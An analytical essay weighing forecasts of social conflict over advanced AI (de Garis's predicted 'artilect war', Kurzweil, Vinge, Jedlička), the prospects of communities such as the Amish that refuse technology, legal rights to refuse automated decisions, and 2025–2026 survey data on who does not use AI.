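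His figure for speed is much further from reality. The supercomputer Colossus, which fills a large building, performed about 2 × 10^20 operations a second in 2025. A hand-held device that performed 10^40 would be 65 doublings ahead of it. At the recent rate for price-performance, one doubling every two and a half years, those doublings would take about 160 years. Each of Colossus's operations involves many switches, but even a thousand switches per operation would shorten the wait by only 25 years.

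Heat is another obstacle. By Landauer's principle, a device that erased 10^40 bits a second would release at least 3 × 10^19 watts, more than a hundred times the power of the sunlight that reaches Earth. De Garis knows that such a device would explode, so he relies on reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits. A reversible circuit has as many outputs as inputs, and one can always recover the inputs from the outputs. The computer calculates an answer, copies it, and runs backwards to its starting state.

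Reversible circuits can in theory give off almost no heat, but they generally have to run slowly to stay cool. De Garis therefore cannot simply combine them with atoms that switch in 10^-15 seconds.

Even an accurate figure for switching speed would not measure intelligence. A chip can switch as often while adding random numbers as while proving a theorem. In 2008 de Garis wrote that the best supercomputers were close to his figure for the brain but far from intelligent by human standards. He expected neuroscience to supply the missing design. Yet he described artilects as having mental capacities "trillions of trillions of times above the human level", as if ability rose in proportion to speed.

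Experience with language models suggests that it does not. Under the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues measured, training a model with 10^24 times as much compute would reduce its error only about 16-fold, even if the law held that far.

The Terrans would have reason to fear even a machine moderately better than people at strategy, engineering and persuasion, so the case for expecting a war does not depend on such enormous numbers.

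### Audience votes and divided loyalties

De Garis often ends his lectures by asking the audience to vote on whether to build artilects despite the risk that they wipe out humanity. He originally expected about 10 percent to say yes, but the votes were roughly 50/50, 60/40 or 40/60. He concluded that such an even split would make the conflict more bitter.

People who choose to attend a lecture on artificial brains do not represent the public, and de Garis does not report how many voted. The question also offered only yes or no, so people who were unsure had to choose one. If 100 people each tossed a coin, the result would fall between 40/60 and 60/40 about 96 percent of the time.

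De Garis considered that people might be voting almost at random because the ideas were new to them. He tried to change the result by describing the horrors of gigadeath more vividly and giving the Terran arguments more weight, but the votes stayed near the middle. This does not rule out random voting, because random votes would also have stayed near the middle after a different lecture.

He explains the votes by saying that most people feel strongly both ways. Only a minority of those he spoke to clearly belonged to one camp, although some told him he deserved to be killed if he continued his work. If he is right, the votes are poor evidence of a coming war, because an audience in which everyone is torn can produce the same result as one split into two hostile halves, but is much more likely to accept a compromise.

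De Garis replies that people will eventually have to choose, because humanity either builds artilects or does not. But his own scenario includes a compromise, a ban on machines above a certain level of intelligence, which would allow household robots but not artilects. People could also disagree about the level without wanting to kill each other.

De Garis predicts a planetary civil war in which opinions matter more than nationality, and compares it to the twentieth century's dispute over who should own capital. That dispute caused revolutions and civil wars, but the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. Nor did shared ideology override national rivalry between the Soviet Union and China, which fought on their border in 1969 although both were communist.

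His argument about robot soldiers raises the same difficulty. He assumes that Americans and Chinese would keep building intelligent machines out of fear of each other, even if many people in both countries were Terrans. If national loyalties are strong enough to sustain that arms race, they may also prevent Terrans from uniting across borders.

### A death toll from three wars

De Garis bases his forecast of billions of deaths on a graph of past wars. It shows about 1 million deaths in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War, and 50 to 100 million in the Second. He extends the trend to the late twenty-first century.

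The forecast death toll depends heavily on the figures chosen for earlier wars. An exponential curve through de Garis's figures for the Napoleonic Wars and the Second World War gives between 4 and 17 billion deaths for a war in 2090, the upper figure being twice the world's present population. Historians usually put the toll of the Napoleonic Wars at several million. With 75 million deaths for the Second World War, raising the Napoleonic figure from 1 million to 5 million lowers the forecast from about 9 billion to 1.5 billion.

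The graph also omits the Taiping Rebellion in China, which killed at least 20 million people in the mid-nineteenth century. Including it would make the trend much less regular. A graph of deaths in major wars can show at most how deadly another one might be, not how likely it is. A large nuclear war could already kill billions of people, mainly through famine, so de Garis's claim about late-century weapons is plausible even without the graph.

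### Whether the Terrans would have to strike

De Garis's Terrans reason that killing a few million Cosmists is better than risking the lives of billions of people. This calculation changes if the Cosmists can fight back. Suppose the Terrans care only about minimising expected deaths among the 8.3 billion people now alive. The table shows how likely they would have to think extermination by artilects was before an attack made sense.

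| Deaths in the war | If the attack is certain to stop artilects | If it has a 50 percent chance of stopping them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| 1 billion | 12% | 22% |
| 4 billion | 48% | 65% |

The better the Cosmists prepare, the weaker the Terrans' reason for attacking them. De Garis's premises therefore partly undermine each other, because both sides have strong reasons to avoid a war that they expect to kill billions of people. Terrans who also care about future generations would attack at a lower probability of extinction, since extinction would prevent those generations from living.

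Deterrence also requires the Terrans to know what the Cosmists can do. Weapons kept in the secret asteroid colony therefore could not deter an attack, and any rumour of them could provoke one.

**Verified agreements** could remove much of both sides' motive for war. If inspectors could show that nobody was building an artilect, the Terrans would not need to attack, and the Cosmists would have less reason to arm. The inspectors would have to detect a violation early enough for governments to stop it. De Garis warns that early detection could be very difficult if nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, ever let individuals build artilects in their basements. Democracies would then have to spy on their citizens to enforce a ban. But he thinks isolated individuals are unlikely to have the necessary equipment.

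The most advanced AI systems currently require data centres that are hard to hide because they cost billions of dollars and use as much electricity as a city. Detection may become harder. If better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given result at the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, in ten years a machine that costs about $30,000 will be able to do work that now needs a billion-dollar one. Progress would probably be slower under a ban, because researchers could no longer test new methods on the largest machines. But monitoring data centres would eventually fail to enforce an agreement unless governments could also slow the spread of better methods.

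**The pace of progress** also affects how likely a war is. In 2001 de Garis expected machines to improve piece by piece over decades, as neuroscientists worked out how the brain functions. Gradual progress gives people time to respond to accidents and negotiate limits. It may also leave the Terrans with no obvious last moment to attack. They could tolerate one small improvement after another until it was too late, and there would be no war even if their fears were justified.

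A sudden intelligence explosion could also prevent the war, since the explosion might be over before the Terrans had organised. De Garis acknowledges that the debate would then become irrelevant. His war therefore requires progress slow enough for two armed camps to form but fast enough to convince the Terrans that they are running out of time.

### Kurzweil's alternative

Kurzweil, who debated de Garis in the BBC programme *Human V2.0*, expects people to merge with their machines, leaving no clear line between people and artilects for two armies to fight over. Someone might receive an implant to restore lost memory, later replace it with a better one, and eventually do most of their thinking with artificial components, but there would be no point at which they suddenly stopped being human.

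De Garis thinks the line would remain obvious because the artificial part would overwhelm the rest. He calculates that even a cubic millimetre of molecular circuitry would have billions of trillions of times the brain's processing capacity. He describes a mother who has such circuitry added to her newborn baby's brain. The child still looks human, but almost none of its thinking is human, and de Garis thinks the mother has in effect killed her baby. He expects Terrans to become more frightened when they cannot tell Cyborgs from ordinary people.

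This reply depends on his hardware figures. If implants improve gradually, early users will differ only slightly from everyone else, and many Terrans will have relatives who use them. That would make a purge harder to organise.

Kurzweil's argument also has a gap, because people do not need a natural boundary to divide into hostile groups. They have often fought over ethnic and religious distinctions that intermarriage and conversion had blurred. Kurzweil himself expects some people to remain without implants in 2099. He gives reasons to think they will be few and powerless, but not that everyone will merge.

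### Upheaval before the machines arrive

De Garis's war could happen even if his artilects are impossible, as long as enough people believe that someone is about to build one. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, generalizes this idea by distinguishing the technological singularity from a "social singularity", a sudden break in social life that people cause because they expect the technological one.

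Jedlička reserves the term for responses that go beyond protests or delays in regulation and are powerful enough to change how companies and governments develop or use AI. He cites de Garis as one of the few writers who have imagined a conflict that could halt or fragment progress, but thinks such writers generally pay too little attention to the social conditions around it.

Jedlička mainly criticises forecasts of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose control of their economy, culture and government to AI systems. In these forecasts, each loss makes the next more likely, but he objects that they treat the public as onlookers. People often organised to resist past technological change. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s.

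He uses a standard example from sociology to explain how expectations influence events. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if it was sound. Beliefs about a technology can work similarly. Investors who expect superhuman machines may fund them and so speed up their development, while frightened voters may demand a ban.

A forecast can also contribute to the conflict it predicts. Marx predicted a struggle between workers and capitalists, and political movements then used his analysis to organise one, while their opponents organised against them. De Garis wrote that a shiver ran up his spine when he realised that his own arguments for Cosmism might one day inspire a political movement and a terrible war.

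Jedlička expects the sides to form mainly around people's interests. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on AI, and a resistance movement of people who have lost work or control over their lives because of it. This is more plausible than a war over humanity's cosmic destiny, because losing a job gives people an immediate reason to organise. It also suggests that governments could reduce the conflict by sharing the gains from AI or protecting some kinds of work, which de Garis does not consider.

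Resistance might stop AI development and prevent the technological singularity, making the prediction self-defeating. It might also fail, and governments that suppressed it could end up stronger. Jedlička expects different results in different countries because their laws, labour protections and political systems differ. He does not predict when an upheaval will happen.

His idea is useful because it shows that people could come into conflict over a technological singularity even if the evidence for one is weak. But he does not say how strong a response must be to count as a social singularity. A strict AI law that slowed development for a few years could be read as either a social singularity or an ordinary regulatory delay.

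Forecasts that change behaviour are also hard to judge afterwards. Terrans who believed de Garis might arm themselves and help cause the war, while governments that believed him might negotiate inspections and prevent it. If no war comes, the reason could be that his warning worked or that his premises were false. Some of those premises can be tested much earlier, by checking whether people form lasting camps over AI and whether those camps come to matter more than party or nationality.

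## Whether those who refuse the technology could live apart

De Garis's Terrans want to stop everyone from building superhuman machines. Other people might ask only to live without the technology themselves. Neither side would then have a reason to strike first, but competition might force the refusers to adopt the technology, or other people's use of it might harm them anyway.

### Vinge's argument that bans fail

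Vinge thought a ban would only let someone else get the technology first, even if every government feared superhuman machines. That argument needs four premises:

1. Advances in automation give their owners a large advantage over everyone else.
2. Someone outside the ban is able to make the next advance.
3. Nobody can persuade, pay or force that person to hold back.
4. The advantage is so large that those who obey the ban eventually abandon it or lose the power to enforce it.

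Vinge argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman mind safe would also make it less capable, so competitors would prefer the more dangerous version.

Past bans on technology give his view some support. In *What Technology Wants*, Kelly (2010) found about 40 cases from the past thousand years in which a nation, culture or religious group officially banned a technology. Most of the bans lasted little longer than the technology would have taken to become obsolete anyway. In 1139 the Catholic Church banned the crossbow, which remained a leading weapon for centuries. In 1299 Florence forbade its bankers to use Arabic numerals, but the rest of Italy adopted them. Kelly concludes that people can postpone a technology but not stop it.

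He also finds that bans have become shorter over time, but his method exaggerates this trend. His chart includes only bans that have ended, so it omits the most successful modern bans, which are still in force. A ban that began in 1950 could appear in a book published in 2010 only if it had lasted less than 60 years, whereas one that began in 1600 could have lasted four centuries.

Kelly thought the reduction of nuclear stockpiles was the only worldwide relinquishment that seemed to be working. He overlooked the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments ended almost all production of the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers had substitutes, so giving up the gases cost little, and Vinge's first premise did not hold in this case.

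Nuclear weapons are a harder test because they do give their owners an advantage. By Kelly's figures, the world's stockpile fell from 65,000 weapons in 1986 to 20,000 when he wrote. The United States and the Soviet Union made deep cuts under agreements that included inspections, so competitors can sometimes restrain each other. But each kept enough weapons to destroy the other, and Kelly notes that the number of countries able to build them was still rising. The example supports limiting superhuman machines more than abolishing them.

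*Making AI Inevitable* raises a different objection, that if superhuman machines do become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed they were. People who believe this have a strong reason to build the machines first. The study identifies the desire for competitive advantage as an element of Vinge's 1993 paper that was missing from his 1983 column.

Whether a company builds the technology can depend on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose two companies each value the outcome at 3 if both hold back, 2 if only they build, 1 if both build, and 0 if only the other builds. Each does better by holding back if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do so, and otherwise by building. Persuading both that a race is inevitable would therefore start one. But if building alone were worth 4, each would do better by building whatever it believed about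 the other, and only an enforceable agreement could stop them.

Nobody knows which version describes AI companies and governments better. Vinge's conclusion requires the second version, but he did not show that it applies to them. He did write that people were free to "establish initial conditions" even if they could not prevent the outcome.

His argument is also about preventing a technology everywhere. A village can give up tractors without the rest of the world doing the same, but it has to live beside people who have them.

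### Two communities that start equal

Suppose two communities start with the same income and the same number of people, and neither population changes. The refusers' income grows by 2 percent a year and the adopters' by 20 percent, the rate in Amodei's "dream scenario" for developing economies. The last column shows how many years of a refuser's income it takes to buy a plot of land, compared with the start.

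| Years | Refusers' income | Adopters' income | Ratio | Price of land in refusers' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 6.19 | 5.1 | 3 |
| 25 | 1.64 | 95.4 | 58 | 30 |
| 50 | 2.69 | 9,100 | 3,381 | 1,691 |

The ratio grows because the growth rates differ. An unequal start alone would not make it grow. Leidich (2017), in *Is the Singularity Steering us Toward the Greatest Inequality in History?*, compares two quantities that start at 1 and 2 and both double a hundred times. He stresses that the difference between them becomes astronomically large, but the second quantity is still only twice the first.

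After 25 years, the refusers earn 64 percent more than at the start, and they can still grow the same food and build the same houses. They are worse off only where they compete with the adopters for something scarce.

Land is the clearest example, because nobody can make much more of it. The table assumes that both communities buy land in one market and always spend the same share of their income on it. The price then rises with their combined income, and after 25 years almost all of that income belongs to the adopters.

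Refusers who own their land can decline to sell, but they may still owe tax on it. At a tax rate of 1 percent, a farm worth five years' income at the start costs the family 5 percent of its annual income in tax. After 25 years the farm is worth 148 years' income, and the annual tax is almost one and a half times what the family earns in a year. A government could prevent this by taxing farmland on what it yields as a farm, as many American states do.

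Refusers who rent land are in a worse position. If they spend 10 percent of their income on land, and other prices stay the same, their cost of living rises by 47 percent in 25 years. They still end up about 11 percent better off, but with only a thirtieth of the land they had. If they spend 20 percent on land, they end up about 25 percent worse off than at the start. So refusers who depend on rented land might not avoid absolute poverty, though others can.

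Defence would become hopeless much sooner. After 25 years, the adopters could spend more on weapons than the refusers' entire income by using just 2 percent of their own. The refusers' safety would then depend on the adopters' restraint or a third party's protection.

The refusers' bargaining power declines for a similar reason. Suppose trade is worth the same amount to each community, a tenth of the refusers' income. After 25 years, ending it would cost the adopters less than 0.2 percent of their income, so a threat by the refusers to stop trading would have little effect.

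The refusers could protect themselves by acquiring a small stake in the adopters' economy early. A right to 1 percent of the adopters' income would cost little at the start, when the two communities are equal. After 25 years it would add 58 percent to the refusers' own income, and after 50 years it would be worth 34 times that income. The stake would help only as long as the adopters' courts upheld it, and some refusers might object to living on the profits of a technology they reject.

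The calculation probably exaggerates the gap, because it assumes that the adopters' growth doesn't benefit the refusers. A refuser who makes furniture by hand, for example, could charge more as customers became richer. Also, no large economy has grown by 20 percent a year for 25 years, let alone 50.

### How the Amish decide what to refuse

According to Elizabethtown College's *Technology*, the Amish buy gas grills and shop tools but refuse cars, which they think would pull the community apart, and most groups refuse electricity from public power lines.

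Each church district makes its own rules. Nolt explains in *You hold the whole world in your hand* that members review these rules twice a year, before communion. Every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. Bishops cannot decide for the church, though they can hurry or delay a question. The burden of proof is on anyone who wants a change.

The Amish make many of their decisions by trial and error between these reviews. *Amish Hackers*, a post on Kelly's blog The Technium, describes how someone who wants to try a device asks the bishop, who may agree if the person is ready to give it up later. Neighbours then watch how it affects the family and the community. Some Amish tried credit cards, for example, and fell into debt that their relatives had to help repay, so church elders ruled against the cards.

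Amish districts have given up technologies that were already in members' homes. Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones in the early 1900s, then collectively disconnected them in 1910 after gossip on the lines caused a series of conflicts. Nolt reports that families later shared telephone booths at the ends of their farm lanes. The Amish often let members use things they are not allowed to own, such as a car with a hired driver, because a technology gives members less independence when they don't own it.

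The method works best for devices whose effects appear slowly and locally. A district can watch the effects of a telephone for ten years and then remove it, but it could not remove a change to a child's genes. Ten years is also a long time to wait if the technology improves every few months.

People who refuse a technology also need a way to deal with those who use it. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Ems describes a furniture maker whose business was at risk because his customers had moved their ordering online. He found a service that turns email into faxes, so he can take their orders without using the internet himself. If customers one day leave their purchasing to AI agents, Amish businesses will need a similar go-between, and someone will have to find it worth providing.

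The Amish also depend on outsiders for materials. Kelly points out that they do not mine the metal in their mowers, refine their kerosene, make their solar panels or train their own doctors. Doing all this themselves would require the kind of heavy industry that their way of life excludes. He therefore calls their refusal a choice that modern technology makes possible.

They also need the state's permission. Elizabethtown College's *Government* explains that the Amish pay income, sales, property and school taxes, but not Social Security tax, because they regard the programme as insurance and refuse its benefits. Congress first granted this exemption only to the self-employed, and in 1982 the Supreme Court ruled that an Amish employer still had to pay the tax for his Amish workers. Such workers had no legal way to refuse until Congress extended the exemption to them in 1988.

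Even so, the Amish population is growing fast. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates that there are 421,200 Amish in North America and that their number doubles about every 20 years. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 percent of the children join the church. The Amish start new settlements partly to find good farmland at reasonable prices. In the two-community example, refusers who doubled every 20 years would need more land just as it became too expensive for them to buy.

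People who refuse technology without such a church have been less successful at living apart. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, tens of thousands of Americans moved to small farms and communes to live simply. Kelly, who took part, recalls that they left one by one because they missed the choices technology offered, and that many started businesses. They had no shared discipline to make staying easier than leaving. Amish discipline also has drawbacks, including the strictly enforced gender roles and limited medicine that Ems mentions.

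### The Luddites and uncontacted peoples

The Luddites are a poor example of people who wanted to live without machines. The framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who began the movement in 1811, earned their living on the stocking frame, a knitting machine invented more than two centuries earlier. They objected to employers who used wide frames to make cheap stockings from cut-up cloth, hired workers who had not served apprenticeships, and paid less than the customary rates. When they broke frames, they often spared those of employers who kept to those rates.

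In Yorkshire, the croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, opposed machines that replaced their skill. They had relied on an old law against one of these machines, the gig mill, but Parliament repealed it in 1809. Kelly compares the Luddites' campaign with bans that governments imposed for economic reasons, but the Luddites had no power to ban anything. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them and made breaking frames punishable by death.

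A cropper could keep using hand shears, but he sold his work in the same market as the machine owners, who could charge less, so refusing the machine meant losing his income. People who refuse a machine in this way need either customers who will pay more for handwork or a law that keeps the machines out of the market. The Amish partly avoid this problem because their church helps members in financial need.

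Uncontacted peoples have no such market. The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, shoot arrows at most visitors, and in 2018 they killed an American missionary. Other isolated groups are less clearly refusing technology, since some may not know what they could have, and others stay hidden because outsiders attacked their ancestors.

Isolated peoples depend on outsiders to protect their isolation. India forbids anyone to approach North Sentinel Island, and its coastguard patrols the surrounding waters. Since 1987 Brazil's policy has been to leave isolated groups alone unless they seek contact, and to keep loggers and miners off their land. Even visitors who mean no harm can endanger these groups, because they have little immunity to common diseases. About half of the Nahua people in Peru died after loggers made contact with them in the 1980s.

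In these cases the weaker group survives because a much stronger state chooses to protect it. Vinge's hope of "benign treatment" for people who remain unaltered depends on the same kind of restraint. States have protected such groups for decades where the land was of little use to others, but much less reliably where it held timber or gold.

### Harms that refusers cannot avoid

People can refuse a brain implant, an AI doctor or an AI tutor for their children, and so avoid whatever harm these do to their users, but other harms reach everyone, including those who refuse.

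| Effect of the technology | Can a refuser avoid it? | What protection would require |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects of an implant | Yes, by declining it | A law against compulsory implants |
| Losing work to cheaper machines | Partly, by selling to people who prefer handwork | Protected markets or income support |
| Rising land prices | Only by already owning land | Taxes based on use, or reserved land |
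| Automated decisions by banks and public offices | Only if a human alternative exists | A legal right to one |
| An engineered pandemic, a war, or machines out of control | No | Limits on what adopters may do |

The last row is the most serious. If the adopters' experiments carried a 1 percent chance each year of a catastrophe that killed everyone, the refusers would face the same risk, or about 39 percent over 50 years. They would miss most of the benefits but might receive some, since Kelly points out that outsiders' inventions, perhaps one day a cure for cancer, also help people who adopt very little.

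Refusers who believe in such a danger cannot protect themselves by moving away. They need a say in what the adopters do, which brings them back to the dispute between Terrans and Cosmists. Peaceful separation is therefore most realistic for technologies that mainly affect their users.

### Gradual disempowerment

Refusers could also come to harm without a catastrophe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends Harari's point about public medicine to economies, governments and cultures. As AI replaces human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, these institutions have less reason to serve people.

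Competition could cause this without any machine seizing power. If a company requires a person to approve every decision, which takes a day, while its rival's AI decides in a second, the rival wins the customers, and the first company drops the requirement or fails. Governments face similar pressure from other governments. People who have lost their economic importance also find it harder to influence the laws that might restore it.

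If this is right, refusing AI protects a person's own habits but not the institutions around them. Refusers could still vote, but the government might depend on taxes from AI companies and take its advice from AI systems. Adopters would lose influence too, so the result would be a loss for people in general more than a division between two groups.

Critics such as Jedlička doubt that the public would let it happen. Another reply is that people whose AI systems served them faithfully could ask those systems to warn them and help defend their interests. That would help people notice the problem, but the company in the example already knows about it and drops human approval because being the only one to keep it would put the company at a disadvantage.

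A law that applied to both companies would remove that pressure, as minimum wages and safety rules do in other industries. The argument is therefore weakest inside a country whose government can still regulate its companies, and strongest between rival countries, where it depends on Vinge's premise that nobody can get the others to hold back.

### Rights to refuse

Some laws already protect people who want a human decision or an offline service. Under Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation, which has applied since 2018, people can refuse decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect them, such as the rejection of a loan application. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but the person can then usually demand that a human review the decision.

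The word "alone" could make this right easy to evade, because a company might have an employee sign whatever the computer recommends. In 2023 the EU's highest court made this harder by ruling that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act of 2025, by contrast, lets organisations automate more decisions as long as people can still ask for human intervention. In the United States, the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) proposed a right to opt out in favour of a human alternative where appropriate, but it had no legal force.

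Rights to offline services are newer. In 2023, 94 percent of voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva approved a constitutional right to "digital integrity", which includes a right to an offline life. In 2024, the Brussels region required public bodies to keep offering services in person, by telephone and by post, and Norway strengthened customers' right to pay in cash.

These laws address the kind of exclusion that Bar-Zeev fears for his rejecters, but not land prices, defence or shared catastrophes. They also cost more per user to honour as fewer people rely on them. A counter that costs $100,000 a year to run costs $10 per visit with 10,000 visits a year, and $1,000 with 100. Governments can spread the expense by putting several agencies at one counter, as France does in its France Services offices.

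## Signs for and against a division so far

Rights to refuse AI matter only if some people want to exercise those rights. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 show how many people do not use generative AI, software that produces text, pictures or program code on request, and some also recorded their reasons. OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022, so the record is too short to show a lasting division, but it can show whether people have begun to sort themselves into the groups that forecasters of a split describe.

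ChatGPT now has about 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly one for every seven people alive. Companies have been slower to adopt AI. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, 22 percent of firms reported using it in 2026, up from 18 percent eight months earlier. A corner shop and a bank count equally in that figure, so it understates the share of people who work for a firm that uses AI.

### How many people do without AI

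In *Why don't people use chatbots?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report that 51 percent of American adults surveyed for the Pew Research Center never use AI chatbots. Ford and Ford (2026), in *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, find fewer non-users in a Census Bureau household survey. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) finds more non-users in the European Union, where national statistics offices questioned about 330,000 people, according to Our World in Data (2026).

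*AI 챗봇 안 쓰는 미국 성인 51%, 거절인가 밀려남인가* ("51% of US adults don't use AI chatbots: refusal or exclusion?"; Lee, 2026) adds South Korea's official survey. Hoodline's *Half of U.S. Workers Still Ghost AI* (2026) describes Gallup's sample, the largest on use at work.

| Survey | People surveyed | What counts as non-use | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | Does not ever use AI chatbots | 51% |
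| US Census Bureau, 2025 | 7,209 US adults | Nobody in the household used an AI tool in the past two months | 43% |
| Eurostat, 2025 | About 330,000 EU residents aged 16 to 74 | Did not use generative AI in the past three months | 67% |
| South Korea, published March 2026 | 50,750 people aged 3 and over | Does not use generative AI | 55.5% |
| Gallup, February 2026 | 23,717 US workers | Uses AI once a year or not at all | About half |

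The results differ partly because the questions were different. The Census Bureau asked about the whole household, so someone who has never used a chatbot counts as a user if another member of the household has. Eurostat asked about the previous three months, so someone who tried ChatGPT earlier and gave it up counts as a non-user.

Many people who don't use chatbots still use AI in other forms. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 60 percent of American adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, while 49 percent use chatbots. So at least 11 percent of adults, or more than a fifth of those who don't use chatbots, read the summaries. Bar-Zeev's rejecters, who would do without AI entirely, must be considerably fewer than half the population.

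### Why people do not use it

The reasons people give in surveys differ greatly depending on how many they are allowed to give. Eurostat asked for one main reason, while Spain's statistics office, INE, accepted several. Pew asked about each reason separately, and the table counts only the reasons people called major.

| Reason for not using AI | EU, main reason | Spain, any reason | US, major reason |
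|---|---|---|---|
| No need or no interest | 64% | 67% | 60% |
| Privacy or security | 7% | 44% | 54% |
| Does not know how | 14% | 43% | 29% |
| Did not know the tools existed | 9% | 25% | – |
| Does not trust the answers | – | – | 45% |

Lack of need or interest is the most common reason people give for not using chatbots, however the question is worded. About half cite privacy when they can give more than one reason, compared with 7 percent when they can give only one. This suggests that many people worry about their data but would not use a chatbot anyway. Better privacy laws would probably persuade fewer people to use chatbots than the American figure of about half implies.

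Browsing records somewhat support the claim that people who say they don't need AI mean it. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households. They measured how much of each household's browsing in 2021 was on sites whose work ChatGPT could later do. Households one standard deviation higher on this measure were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by December 2024. The effect is small, but it is in the direction one would expect if need drives adoption.

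People who have no use for a chatbot have neither refused the technology nor been shut out of it. They could quickly become users if an employer or a public office gave them a reason, so it would be wrong to count them on either side of a split.

### How many people refuse

The Census Bureau asked whether people had actively opted out of AI. Among non-users who answered yes or no, 32 percent said yes. Ford and Ford leave out about a fifth of non-users, mostly people who were unsure. If none of those people had opted out, active refusers make up about 11 percent of American adults. If they had opted out at the same rate as the rest, the share is about 14 percent. Even the lower estimate may be too high, because opting out could mean refusing AI on principle or just switching off a feature on a phone.

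Looking at people who already have AI available also helps separate refusal from lack of access. Fortune's *Why are workers resisting AI?* (2026) reports a Gallup survey of workers who do not use the AI tools their company provides. Of these, 46 percent prefer to keep working as they do now, and about four in ten cite ethical opposition, privacy or doubts that AI would help. Habit is thus at least as common a reason as objection among these workers.

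Amodei's opt-out problem is the fear that people with poor judgement will refuse AI and fall further behind. Ford and Ford find that active refusal among non-users is largely unrelated to age and income. Women opt out more often than men, and members of ethnic minorities less often than white people. From this pattern, the people who refuse AI do not seem to be forming an underclass.

Some evidence supports Amodei, however. In *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions*, Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues (2026) found that Americans with above-median cognitive ability were more likely to use systems such as ChatGPT. The study concerns use in general, and most non-users have not refused AI. But if AI does improve its users' decisions, his feedback loop would require an uneven start like this one.

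His proposed remedy, better public understanding, looks less promising. Ford and Ford describe a survey of 100,000 Danish workers by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who told workers what AI could do in their jobs. This changed the workers' beliefs but had little effect on whether they used ChatGPT. The main barriers to using it were employers' restrictions and a need for training.

Refusing to use AI may already cost some people money. Lee cites the accounting firm PwC, which analyzed more than a billion job advertisements in 27 countries and found that jobs requiring specific AI skills offered 62 percent more pay on average. Such jobs may be in better-paid fields anyway, so an office worker who avoids chatbots is giving up much less than that.

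### Whether non-users stay non-users

In the Pew survey, 67 percent of non-users thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot within a year, including 40 percent who said it was "not at all" likely. Those who answered "not at all" make up a fifth of all American adults. Another 21 percent of non-users thought it at least somewhat likely that they would start.

Such intentions are a poor guide to the use of a technology that changes every few months. Following the same people over time would be better. Angrisani and colleagues surveyed a panel of 12,224 Americans twice, a year apart, but their main results are about gaps between groups, not how many individuals started or stopped using it.

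Repeated surveys of different people can still give a minimum for the share of non-users who later started. Pew found that 67 percent of American adults were non-users of chatbots in August 2024 and 51 percent in February 2026. If the two figures are comparable, at least 24 percent of the earlier non-users started within those 18 months, and more if any users stopped. Between the two surveys, Pew changed its question from whether people had ever used a chatbot to whether they ever use one. This probably makes the rise in use look smaller than it was, because people who have given up chatbots no longer count as users.

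AI use at work has changed similarly over a shorter period. The share of people who never use AI at their workplace fell from 58 percent in April 2025 to 45 percent that November, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). This means at least 22 percent of the earlier non-users started within seven months, although the November sample of 1,090 adults is small enough that the true figure could differ by several points.

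If a quarter of the remaining chatbot non-users started every 18 months, their share would halve from 51 percent by late 2029. Adoption may be slower, because the most willing people start first. Among Americans aged 65 and over, 77 percent still do not use chatbots.

### Gaps between incomes, ages and countries

In the United States, 41 percent of lower-income adults use chatbots, compared with 66 percent of upper-income adults, according to Gottfried and colleagues. The Census Bureau's data show a wider gap by education, from 42 percent of people who never went to college to 80 percent of those with a graduate degree. Imagining the Digital Future's *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025) found "strikingly small" differences by income and education in early 2025, but the larger surveys contradict it.

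Money is less clearly the obstacle. Basic chatbots are free, and Pew did not offer cost as a reason for non-use. Ford and Ford find that income predicts whether a household uses AI but has little effect on how many different things users do with it. A more likely explanation is that better-paid people have more office work that a chatbot can help with. In the Census Bureau's data, 80 percent of people who work from home use AI, against 52 percent of everyone else.

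Blank and colleagues report that such gaps between income and age groups widened from 2021 to 2024, with little sign of convergence. Their data leave out phones, so the study may miss many people who do not own a good computer. Angrisani and colleagues, whose panel does not have this problem, also conclude that the gaps are not closing and that many seem to be widening.

The gap in chatbot use between American men and women has nearly closed. In 2024, 39 percent of men and 28 percent of women used chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *The Gender Gap in AI* (2026). By 2026, the figures were 50 and 47 percent. Men are still more likely to use chatbots every day (27 percent, compared with 20 percent of women), so part of the difference is now in how often people use them.

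A gap that widens for a few years does not show that a group has been left behind for good. Suppose two groups follow the same logistic curve towards complete adoption, with the second two years behind the first. The gap between them grows more than tenfold before it shrinks.

| Year | First group | Second group | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% | 4 |
| 2 | 27% | 5% | 22 |
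| 4 | 73% | 27% | 46 |
| 6 | 95% | 73% | 22 |
| 8 | 99% | 95% | 4 |

The American gaps by income and age could be at the stage of year 2 or 4, or they could be permanent, if older or poorer people level off at a lower ceiling. It is too early to tell from the data. NORC already finds that the age gap is narrowing.

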